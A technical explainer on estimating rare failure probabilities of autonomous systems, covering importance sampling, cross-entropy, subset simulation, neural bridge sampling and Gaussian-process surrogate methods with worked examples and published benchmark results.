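Random runs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure probability because each run had the same chance of hitting one. A search that finds no failure gives no such bound, since it may never have tried the conditions that cause one. Lee and colleagues' algorithm found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether one was impossible or the algorithm had missed it.

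Wang and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the most dangerous runs. Random sampling had already found 1,028 collisions involving cars arriving from the south, but the cross-entropy method found none in about 32 hours of computing. The collisions were widely scattered, and a single normal distribution could not describe them.

A guided search can do worse than random sampling. On one requirement for a neural network controller, the language model used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a failure in only one of ten trials of up to 100 runs each. Random sampling found a failure in all ten trials, after 39 runs on average.

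Engineers can instead measure how thoroughly their tests cover the possible inputs. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, the size of the largest untested region. This works when there are only a few inputs, but not for the 96 in the crossroads problem that Delecki and colleagues studied. Even a small untested region could contain a failure if the system's behaviour changes abruptly there.

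A more practical check is to run the same search on an older version of the system that has a known, rare failure. If the search misses that failure, finding nothing in the new version is little evidence that it has no failures. If the search finds it, the engineers have some reason to think it would also have found similar failures in the new version, but this doesn't show that it would have found other kinds.

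## Estimating rare failures with importance sampling and staged sampling

A search that seeks out dangerous cases can still yield a failure probability if engineers correct for how often it drew them. The correction is called importance sampling. The tester draws test cases from a proposal distribution, q(x), under which failures are more common than under the operational model, p(x). Each case then receives an importance weight:

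w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If the proposal draws a certain gust 1,000 times as often as it occurs in service, a crash in that gust counts as a thousandth of a crash. After n runs, the estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by n:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

The average value of this estimate is the true failure probability, P, because q cancels out:

∫ q(x) f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] dx = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx = P

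The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repeats. A single estimate can still be far off, and its variance indicates by how much:

Var(P̂) = (1/n) [∫ f(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − P²]

The integral becomes large if the proposal rarely draws some failures that are fairly likely in service, because q(x) is then much smaller than the numerator it divides.

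### The ideal proposal and a practical one

The variance is exactly zero for one proposal:

q*(x) = f(x) p(x)/P

This is the operational model restricted to failures and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. Every run would fail and have weight P, so one run would give the exact answer. But building it requires knowing P and which inputs cause failures, which is what the test is meant to find out, so engineers try to approximate it. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes one common way, which is to fit a fast approximation of the simulator, use it to predict where failures lie, and place the proposal there.

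Even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a system fails when its only input, which follows a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so random sampling takes about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10 per cent.

Now let the tester draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4. About half the runs fail. The weight of a run is e^(8−4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. The integral in the variance formula works out as

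e¹⁶ × [1 − Φ(8)] ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. This is 5.5 times P², so the variance is 4.5P²/n and the relative error is √(4.5/n). An error of 10 per cent takes about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than random sampling.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose the same system also fails when the input falls below −4. The two failure regions are equally likely, so the true failure probability doubles to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows only about the upper region will keep the proposal centred at 4. That proposal draws a value below −4 about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs, so the tester will almost certainly never see a failure in the lower region.

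| Proposal | Runs | Estimate the tester will typically get | Relative error the tester will calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at 4 | 450 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| Centred at 4 | 45,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1% |
| Half the runs centred at 4, half at −4 | 450 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% |

The first two rows give half the true probability. More runs only make the tester more confident in this wrong figure, because the tester calculates the error from the weights in the sample, and the missing failures contributed none.

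The estimate in those rows is still mathematically unbiased. A run that landed at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion and would raise the estimated probability to an impossible value in the tens of millions. Averaged over an enormous number of repeats, these results would make up for the missing half. This doesn't help an engineer who runs the test once, so a claim that an importance sampling estimate is unbiased should count for little without evidence that the proposal covers every failure region.

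The third row shows that covering both regions takes no extra computation in this example. The hard part is discovering the lower region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that importance sampling of black-box systems can lead to "dangerous underestimation" that diagnostic checks do not detect.

### Unstable weights

Importance sampling can also give inaccurate estimates even when the proposal covers every failure region. If a scenario consists of many disturbances, its weight is the product of one ratio for each, the disturbance's probability under the operational model divided by its probability under the proposal. Small differences in these ratios can therefore produce enormous differences in weight between runs. If a scenario has 200 disturbances and each is 5 per cent more likely under the operational model than under the proposal,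 its weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each is 5 per cent less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

The effect grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose d inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.5. The mean squared weight is then e^(d/4). Since the mean weight is always 1, a mean squared weight far above 1 means that a few runs account for most of the total weight.

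| Inputs shifted by 0.5 | Mean squared weight | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 270,000 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000004 |

With 100 inputs, half of the total weight comes, on average, from about one run in 3.5 million. A tester with 10,000 runs will probably see none of these and get an estimate that is much too low. If one does appear, its weight will dominate the estimate.

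Large weights on safe runs do no harm, because f(x) is zero for those runs. In the one-input example, the mean squared weight over all runs is almost 9 million, yet 450 runs are enough, because the large weights belong to low inputs and only high inputs cause failures. Shifting inputs that don't affect failure is harmful, because it increases the mean squared weight among failures without producing more failures. If only one of the 100 inputs matters, shifting the other 99 makes that mean more than 50 billion times larger.

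Botev and Kroese (2008) reported a consensus that importance sampling should not be used for high-dimensional problems. Researchers have since tried to make it work for them. Delecki and colleagues agree that earlier versions do not scale to long scenarios with many possible states, and use a proposal distribution that depends on the state of the simulation at each step. Such a proposal can keep the original distribution of disturbances while the vehicle is in no danger. The likelihood ratio for those steps is then 1, so they add nothing to the spread of the importance weights.

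### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal in stages. Engineers supply a simulator that measures each run's robustness. They also supply an operational model whose density they can calculate, and a family of candidate proposals, such as all normal distributions. Corso and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Draw a set of cases from the current proposal, which starts close to the operational model, and simulate them.
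2. Set a temporary failure limit so that a chosen share of the runs, often between 1 and 20 per cent, falls on the wrong side of it.
3. Refit the proposal to those runs, weighting each by p(x)/q(x), and return to step 1.
4. When the temporary limit reaches the real one, use the final proposal to estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

The refitting step looks for the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal, q*. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[q*(x)/q(x)] over cases drawn from q*. For normal distributions, this requires no search because the new mean is the weighted average of the selected cases.

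In the example with a single failure region above 4, suppose the method selects 10 per cent of runs in each round and refits only the mean. The first limit is 1.28, because a tenth of standard normal values exceed it. The mean moves from 0 to about 1.8 in the first round, then to 3.3 in the second and 4.2 in the third. With 1,000 runs per round and 450 for the final estimate, the whole procedure takes about 3,500 runs, and it does not require knowing in advance where the failures are.

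The temporary limits are necessary because the first 1,000 runs would probably contain no real failures to fit. Researchers have applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance systems and driving software.

Its main weakness is that it depends on the chosen family of proposal distributions. If the system fails when its input is above 4 or below −4, the selected cases from both ends average zero, so a proposal that can only move its mean stays where it started. A proposal that can also change its spread becomes about four times as wide, and about a third of its runs then fail, which is adequate with one input. But with many inputs, a wide distribution centered between the two failure regions draws mostly safe cases.

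A proposal that combines several normal distributions can cover separate regions, but only if the early rounds reach all of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when failures form several clusters.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, uses no importance weights. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, each a step closer to failure, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

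P(fail) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_K | F_(K−1))

F₁ is the event that robustness falls below a fairly generous limit, F₂ that it falls below a stricter one, and F_K is failure. The probability of F₁, and of each later event given the one before it, is large enough to estimate by ordinary counting.

Engineers supply the operational model, a robustness score and a rule for making small random changes to a test case. The adaptive version that Corso and colleagues set out chooses the limits as it goes:

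1. Draw N cases from the operational model, simulate them and sort them by robustness.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth, for example, and set the next limit at the edge of that group.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N cases again.
4. Change each copy at random several times, rejecting any change that would take it back over the limit. Accept the others in such a way that likely cases remain more common than unlikely ones.
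5. Repeat from the sorting step until the limit reaches failure, then multiply the shares that survived.

For the input that fails above 4, the limits are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. Of the cases above 3.72, 31.7 per cent exceed 4, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317 = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵

This takes at least 19,000 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, far more than the 450 with a good proposal but far fewer than 3.2 million. The actual number is higher because the changed copies resemble the cases they came from, so they provide less information than independent ones. However, engineers don't have to design a proposal, and the method also produces a sample of failures in roughly the proportions in which they would occur in service.

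Staged sampling saves more runs as failures become rarer. If a failure is ten times rarer, staged sampling needs one more stage, while random sampling needs ten times as many runs. With 20,000 runs per stage, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about 180,000 runs, compared with 100 billion for random sampling. At 10 seconds per run on one machine, staged sampling would take three weeks and random sampling 32,000 years.

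Such a small total is possible only if the robustness score falls as inputs approach each failure region. Suppose instead that the score rises as the input decreases from 4 and does not drop until the input passes −4. A case at −3.9 then has one of the highest scores in the sample, so the first cut removes it. The estimate is again half the true value. Repeating the procedure would not reveal the mistake, because nearly every repeat would lose the same cases.

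Some systems have no natural score for how close they came to failing. The distance between two aircraft is easy to measure, but it is less clear how close an image classifier came to mistaking one object for another. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how near that list is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a tuned conventional score.

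The method needs examples of failure before it starts, and a measure built from them may score a completely different kind of failure as safe. If the assumptions behind its guarantee hold, the estimate has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being at least 20 times the probability it targets. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below that probability, and a certification authority worries more about estimates that are too low.

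### Neural bridge sampling

Subset simulation discards every case on the wrong side of a limit, however narrowly it missed. In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced these hard limits with gradual ones. Let r(x) be the robustness of a safe run, and set it to zero for any failure. At stage k, the method draws cases in proportion to

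p(x) e^(−βₖ r(x))

When β is 0, this is the operational model. As β grows, safe cases become rarer in proportion to how safe they are, until nearly all the cases are failures. The procedure needs the operational model, a robustness score and the score's gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would affect the score.

1. Draw N cases from the operational model and simulate them.
2. Raise β far enough to favour dangerous cases, but not so far that few of the current cases remain useful.
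3. Resample the cases, giving dangerous ones a better chance of selection, and move each one several times. The moves resemble those of a ball rolling over a landscape in which the low ground is both likely in service and close to failure.
4. Train a neural network to map the new cases onto a standard normal distribution.
5. Estimate how much the total of the expression above has shrunk since the last stage, and repeat until a set share of the cases are failures.

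The failure probability is the product of all these shrinkage ratios and the share of the final cases that fail. If β has risen by Δ, the ratio for one stage is

[average of e^(−Δr/2) over the old cases] ÷ [average of e^(Δr/2) over the new cases]

This "bridge" uses cases from both sides of the step and is accurate when the two sets overlap. The neural network increases the overlap by mapping both sets onto nearly the same distribution.

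Each move requires a new simulation. With N cases, K stages and T moves per stage, the method needs N(1 + KT) simulations, plus 2KN for the neural mapping. For example, 1,000 cases, five stages and ten moves per stage require 61,000 simulations in total.

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with random sampling and multilevel splitting, giving each the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials.

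| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing car, first driver | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, second driver | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

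Both staged methods did well on the rockets, which had 100 inputs describing gusts of wind. On the hill-climbing car, multilevel splitting did worse than random sampling. The failures formed a thin, sharply curved region, and random changes to a case kept moving it outside that region.

Two of the results are also warnings for certification. Other researchers had proved that the hill-climbing controller would succeed from any starting position in a given range, provided it started at rest, but small random starting speeds were enough to produce the failures in the table. The two racing drivers, both neural networks, had nearly identical average scores of 903 and 899, so comparing averages would not have revealed that one failed more than twice as often as the other.

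An error of 35 or 48 per cent is large, but small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻³. The racing simulator could not supply gradients because it drew images, so the researchers estimated them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the simulator that needs little compute. Their mathematical guarantee applies only as the number of cases and the number of moves grow without limit. With enough moves the cases would reach every failure region, but nobody can tell from a finite run whether they have. The method also takes the operational model as given, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between that model and real conditions could lead to overconfidence.

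### Testing a real car among virtual traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known driving experiment of this kind. The researchers trained virtual background vehicles to create dangerous situations for a physical car running the open-source driving software Autoware. The car drove on highway and urban test tracks while an augmented-reality system fed it the virtual traffic as if the other vehicles were there.

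Almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful, so a learning algorithm that trains on all of it gets very little information about crashes. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment the method would keep.

This approach also helps stabilize the weights. The background vehicles depart from the model of ordinary driving only at critical moments, so a run's weight is the product of a few ratios rather than thousands.

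The tests were between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. With that speed-up, the 51 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a crash rate to within 20 per cent would shrink to between 510 and 51,000 miles. This is only an illustration, because the speed-up depends on the vehicle and on how rare its crashes are. Feng and colleagues describe the acceleration as involving no "loss of unbiasedness", but as always this is relative to the operational model, here a model of human driving that they built from recorded traffic.

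Later work has moved towards commercial software, such as Torc's. Warner and colleagues describe the methods they used on Torc's software as importance sampling, but they aimed to find and diagnose collisions, not to estimate how often collisions would happen in service.

### Upper bounds from an enlarged failure region

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) seeks only an upper bound on the failure probability, which is enough to show that a system meets a limit. It first simulates a wide range of cases and trains a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. It then enlarges the predicted failure region until, ideally, the region contains every real failure. If it does, the probability of the enlarged region is an upper bound.

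Importance sampling estimates the probability of the enlarged region. The proposal distribution combines several normal distributions, each centred on a point where part of the region comes closest to ordinary conditions. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, explains that leaving out any of these points can make the weights extremely large. This stage needs no further simulation, because the neural network determines whether a case lies inside the region.

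In the one-input example, suppose the highest safe value that engineers have simulated is 3.5 and the lowest failure is 4.2. The boundary must lie between them, so the engineers count every value above 3.5 as a failure. This gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability, about seven times the true value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is valid, and more simulations near the boundary would tighten it.

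The reasoning only works if the failure region is monotone, meaning that any input worse than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. This is plausible for some inputs. If a car stops in time on a wet road, it should also stop in time from a lower speed. But if the system also fails below −4, the assumption is false, and a safe run at 3.5 would wrongly count as proof that −5 is safe. The supposed upper bound would then leave out half the failures. In this case it is loose enough to still exceed the true failure probability, but it would fall below it after enough extra simulations near 4.

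Engineers can also enlarge the region by adjusting the neural network's cut-off until the network no longer classifies any known failure as safe. This avoids the need for monotonicity, but it only ensures that the region covers the known failures. Arief acknowledges that over-approximation might not be easy to guarantee. He also notes that the bound becomes looser as the number of inputs grows, and that the method is of little use to anyone who needs an accurate estimate.

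### Guarantees after a finite number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does not require engineers to find every failure region. They draw only a share α of the test cases from a proposal aimed at predicted failures, and take the rest from the operational model:

q(x) = α q_s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

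Here q_s is the part of the mixture aimed at failures. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 1/2, the largest possible weight is 2, instead of the 26 billion in the earlier example. Statisticians call q a defensive mixture.

With the weights capped, a standard inequality limits how far the estimate can fall below the truth. With probability at least 1 − β,

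P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/[3(N − 1)(1 − α)]

where N is the number of runs and V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. The proposal must be fixed before these runs begin, and the runs must be independent.

The researchers tested the bound on a small four-rotor aircraft that had to stay within a range of heights. They used a Gaussian process to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure, but it missed some of them. They drew 15 per cent of cases from the predicted region and 85 per cent from the operational model. After a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the same number of random runs. The bound stayed above the true probability of about 0.0137 because the cases drawn from the operational model could still include the failures the Gaussian process had missed.

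For very small probabilities, the last term in the formula is the main limitation. At 95 per cent confidence, it equals about 8.6/[(1 − α)N], even if no run fails. With equal shares, a claim of less than one failure in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs, whereas by the rule of three, 3 million random runs without a failure would support the same claim.

A sharper inequality could reduce the 17 million runs, but no proposal could guarantee the result with far fewer than 3 million without some assumption about where failures can lie. The probabilities in a proposal add up to 1, so drawing more cases from one part of the domain means drawing fewer from another, which could contain an unknown failure region. Suppose half the runs come from the operational model and the targeted half never reaches a hidden failure region with a probability of one in a million. The tester then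 needs 6 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting that region.

When engineers know which conditions lead to failures, importance sampling can estimate the probability of those failures with thousands of times fewer tests. To rule out unknown failures with equally few tests, they need evidence about how the system behaves between the tested cases, such as a physical reason why lower speeds are safer.

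## Using surrogate models when each simulation is expensive

A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of the system and simulator, fitted to a limited number of runs. It gives engineers some evidence about untested cases and is most useful when runs are slow. At ten minutes per run, 1,000 runs take a week, and the 19,000 that subset simulation needed in the one-input example would take more than four months. A surrogate fitted to the 1,000 runs can quickly predict the outcomes of millions of other cases. The accuracy of the resulting failure probability estimate depends on those predictions, so engineers also need to know how uncertain each one is.

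### A prediction and its uncertainty

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the simulator's unknown outputs as normally distributed, and assumes that the closer two inputs are, the more strongly their outputs are correlated.

Suppose a simulator outputs how far beyond the start of the runway an aircraft touches down, so a negative distance is a failure. Before running it, engineers assume that the distance has a mean of 0 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres at every glide slope angle, and that the distances at two angles d degrees apart have a correlation of e^(−d). They run the simulator once, at 3 degrees, and the aircraft touches down 10 metres beyond the start.

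If the distance at another angle has correlation ρ with the distance at the tested angle, its predicted value is ρ times the observed 10 metres, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times the original 10 metres.

| Difference from the tested angle | Predicted distance | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 metres | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1° | 9.0 metres | 4.3 metres | 2% |
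| 0.7° | 5.0 metres | 8.7 metres | 28% |
| 2.3° | 1.0 metre | 9.9 metres | 46% |

Far from the tested angle, the prediction returns to what the engineers assumed at the start. With several runs, the same reasoning gives

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here μ(x) is the prediction at x, σ(x) is its standard deviation and y lists the outputs so far. The vector k(x) holds the covariances between the output at x and each tested output, K holds the covariances among the tested outputs, and k(x, x) is the variance at x before any runs. Engineers have to choose the kernel, the function that gives all these covariances. If they assume outputs change more slowly with x than they do, every standard deviation in the table will be too small.

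To choose the next run, engineers score every untested input with an acquisition function and simulate the input with the best score. A common score combines the prediction with its uncertainty. For example, an engineer looking for short landings could pick the angle with the lowest value of the prediction minus one standard deviation. This value is 4.8 metres at a difference of 0.1 degrees and −8.9 metres at 2.3 degrees, so the next run would be far from the first. As more runs reduce the uncertainty, the choice depends more on the predictions.

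### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues built their method, Bayesian safety validation, for systems such as a runway detector that report only success or failure. A Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones could predict impossible probabilities such as −0.2 or 1.3. The method therefore fits the process to a transformed output, the logit:

z = ln[y/(1 − y)]

The logit is infinite when y is 0 or 1, so the method first moves these values slightly inwards. If it uses 0.01 and 0.99, a success becomes −4.6 and a failure becomes +4.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns each prediction z back into a number between 0 and 1, and a small adjustment undoes the inward shift. The result, f̂(x), is the predicted probability of failure at x. The predicted boundary between success and failure lies where f̂(x) is 0.5.

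Each round of the method adds three simulations, one chosen by each of three rules:

- **Explore uncertainty.** Simulate the input with the largest value of σ(x) p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant.
- **Refine the failure boundary.** Simulate the input with the largest value of [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ(x)] p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) peaks at the predicted boundary, and λ, which Moss and colleagues set to 0.1, adds a little weight for uncertainty.
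- **Sample predicted failures.** Draw an input at random from the operational model, restricted to inputs where f̂(x) + λσ(x) is at least 0.5.

The exponent 1/αt makes the search start with likely conditions and widen over time. If α is 1, a condition 100 times less likely than another gets a hundredth of the other's weight in the first round and 63 per cent of it in the tenth. The third rule imitates the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

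After the three simulations, the method refits the Gaussian process to all the runs so far and starts the next round, repeating until the budget runs out.

The failure probability comes from the surrogate. For two inputs, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the domain and calculates

P̂ = Σ p(x) ĝ(x) / Σ p(x)

where ĝ(x) is 1 if f̂(x) is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This takes 250,000 predictions and no further simulations.

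That calculation is for deterministic systems. If a system's result can vary for the same input, the method instead weights the outcomes it has observed, as in ordinary importance sampling. Moss and colleagues tested this version on a simulated decision-making problem with a failure probability of about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. The system failed in about 9 per cent of the method's runs, roughly 200 times the share in random sampling.

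### Tests with known answers

The researchers compared the deterministic version of Bayesian safety validation with random sampling on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure probability. They gave random sampling about 250,000 runs per trial. Bayesian safety validation converged on an accurate estimate with fewer than 1,000 runs in all three problems, and with closer to 100 in two of them. In the problem designed to resemble the runway detector, random sampling produced no estimate.

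This advantage comes partly from the surrogate and partly from the choice of runs. To separate the two, Moss and colleagues fitted the same Gaussian process to 999 runs chosen in other ways. On the problem resembling the runway detector, an evenly spaced grid gave an error of 58 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the three rules. On a problem whose failures lay among fairly common conditions, the errors were 0.3 and 0.1 per cent respectively. Careful selection therefore matters most when failures lie among unlikely conditions.

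Another experiment tested the rules separately and in combination. The system failed in two separate squares, one less likely than the other. Each version of the method had 90 runs, and the results are averages over five trials.

| Rules used | Error in the failure probability | Runs that failed | Inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertainty | 4.4% | 4% | 98% |
| Refine the boundary | 94% | 41% | 96% |
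| Sample predicted failures | 22% | 71% | 96% |
| Explore and refine | 18% | 19% | 98% |
| Refine and sample | 25% | 44% | 96% |
| Explore and sample | 10% | 32% | 98% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% | 98% |

Boundary refinement performed so badly alone because, without exploration, it can use its runs on one failure region and never search for another. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. The surrogate classified 96 per cent of the domain correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94 per cent.

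Combining all three rules gave the lowest error, 3.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for exploration alone, but five trials are too few to be sure of the difference. The clearer benefit of the combination is that it found about 27 failures in 90 runs, compared with four for exploration alone, which gives engineers far more cases to diagnose.

### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to their neural-network runway detector, using the flight simulator X-Plane to draw the images. A failure was a missed runway. The tests varied the two inputs as follows:

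| Input | Range tested | Operational model |
|---|---|---|
| Glide slope angle | 1 to 7 degrees | Normal, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 |
| Distance to the runway | 0.1 to 4 nautical miles | The upper half of a normal distribution centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 before truncation, cut off at 4 |

The second distribution makes short distances the most common, because a detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

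After 333 rounds, or 999 simulations, the method had found 571 failures in several separate regions. It estimated the failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, and this estimate had settled after just over 400 simulations. At that probability, 999 random simulations would produce about six failures. That is enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of about 40 per cent, but too few for engineers to see where the detector goes wrong.

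The estimate applies to a single image, not to a whole landing, and misses in successive images are not independent.

Nobody knows the true failure probability of this detector, so the study cannot show that its estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ is right. The estimate's convergence is weak evidence, because an estimate that misses a failure region can also converge. But a failure probability near 0.6 per cent is high enough to check directly by random sampling. About 17,000 runs would give a relative standard error of 10 per cent, and at 10 seconds per run they would take two days on one machine. This check would test the surrogate better than another thousand carefully chosen runs, and it becomes impractical only for much rarer failures.

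### Errors that sampling theory does not cover

Moss and colleagues present importance sampling as a source of unbiased estimates, and with true outcomes it is. In the grid calculation, however, the surrogate supplies the outcomes. Apart from the small error due to the grid's spacing, the estimate is wrong by exactly

P̂ − P = P(false alarm) − P(missed failure)

The error in the estimated failure probability is the probability of a false alarm (a safe case that the surrogate classifies as a failure) minus the probability of a missed failure (a failure that it classifies as safe). Suppose the true failure probability is 0.58 per cent and the surrogate misclassifies 1 per cent of cases, weighted by how likely they are in service. Missed failures can account for at most 0.58 percentage points of that 1 per cent, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.58 per cent. If the true failure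 probability is one in a million, the probabilities of false alarms and missed failures must differ by less than one in 10 million for the estimate to be within 10 per cent of the true value.

A finer grid only makes the estimate of the surrogate's failure probability more precise, so it does not reduce this error. *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) separates the uncertainty in such estimates into a part from the surrogate and a part from the sampling. With 250,000 grid points, almost all the uncertainty comes from the surrogate.

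The standard deviations of a Gaussian process give some indication of that uncertainty, but they depend on the kernel. Another weakness, specific to this design, is that the predicted probability returns to 0.5 far from every run. Because 0.5 is also the cut-off for counting an input as a failure, very weak correlations with distant runs decide how inputs there are classified.

Engineers can correct part of the surrogate's error by simulating the doubtful cases. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) reports an earlier proof that sampling a surrogate alone may give a wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is, because a tiny error in the output can move a case across the failure threshold. A hybrid method corrects this by using the surrogate where its prediction is far from the threshold and running the true model where it is close. With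 a suitable margin around the threshold, the error in the failure probability stays below any chosen limit.

Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, used this idea to divide a fixed number of runs. They had 150 runs for a test function with two inputs, four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate stopped improving after about 100 runs had been used to locate the failure boundary, although the usual practice is to use all of them for that.

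The method therefore switches to a second stage, in which it draws a very large sample from the operational model, 35 million cases in this example, and classifies them all with the surrogate. It stops refining the boundary once two updates in a row change the estimate by less than the random error expected from a sample of that size, here about 2 per cent of the failure probability. The remaining simulator runs go to the sampled cases with the most uncertain classifications, those with a predicted chance of failure closest to 50 per cent. The final estimate uses the simulator's results for these cases and the surrogate's for the rest.

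This corrects errors near a known boundary but misses any failure region where the surrogate predicts success with high confidence, because those cases are never rechecked.

### Limits on size

Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs normally requires inverting an n by n matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of n. If fitting 1,000 runs takes one second, fitting 10,000 takes about 17 minutes and fitting 100,000 takes more than 11 days. The method also refits the Gaussian process after every round. Faster approximations exist, but they add another source of error. Gaussian processes therefore suit problems where the simulator is so slow that engineers will never have more than a few thousand runs.

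The number of inputs is a more serious limit. Moss and colleagues suggest extending the runway study to the aircraft's roll angle, the time of day, the weather and other runways. With two inputs, 1,000 runs can form a grid with about 32 values of each. With six inputs, the same number of runs can cover only about three values of each, leaving most of the domain far from any run. The final grid, with 500 values per input, would also become too large to use. A two-input study is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work with the hundreds of disturbances in a driving scenario.

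### Using the surrogate only to choose the tests

Alternatively, testers can use the surrogate only to choose test cases and take every outcome from the simulator. Booth and Renganathan rejected this approach in 2024 because they found importance sampling too variable with only a few hundred runs. They also objected that two testers could run the same cases, see the same outcomes and still report different probabilities, because the weights depend on each tester's proposal distribution.

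In 2026 the same two researchers argued for the opposite priority. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* treats the proposal as the main thing to learn:

1. Simulate a few cases and fit a Gaussian process to the simulator's numerical output.
2. Draw 10 million cases from the operational model and use the Gaussian process to calculate each one's chance of failure.
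3. Place a small bell curve around each case, weighted by roughly that chance, and add the curves together to form a proposal distribution.
4. Draw a small batch of cases, most of them from this proposal and the rest from the operational model, and simulate them.
5. Refit the Gaussian process and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Weight each simulated failure by its probability density in service divided by its average density under all the distributions used so far.

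This method uses every run both to fit the surrogate and to estimate the probability, whereas earlier methods used separate runs for each. It needs a numerical output, such as a distance, so it would not work directly on a detector that reports only success or failure.

The cases from the operational model in step 4 protect against failure regions that the surrogate has missed. Their share in round n is 0.3/n^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so it shrinks slowly enough that unlimited testing would reach every region. With a limited number of runs, the protection is much weaker. If γ is 0.5 and each batch has five cases, only about 28 of the first 500 runs come from the operational model, and they would almost certainly miss a hidden failure region with a probability of one in a million.

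In tests with known answers, the method needed few simulation runs. On a model of a loaded beam with four inputs, it accurately estimated a failure probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ after about 75 runs. On a model of a rotating shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, it needed fewer than 100. Random sampling would take about 21 million runs to estimate the shaft's failure probability to within 10 per cent.

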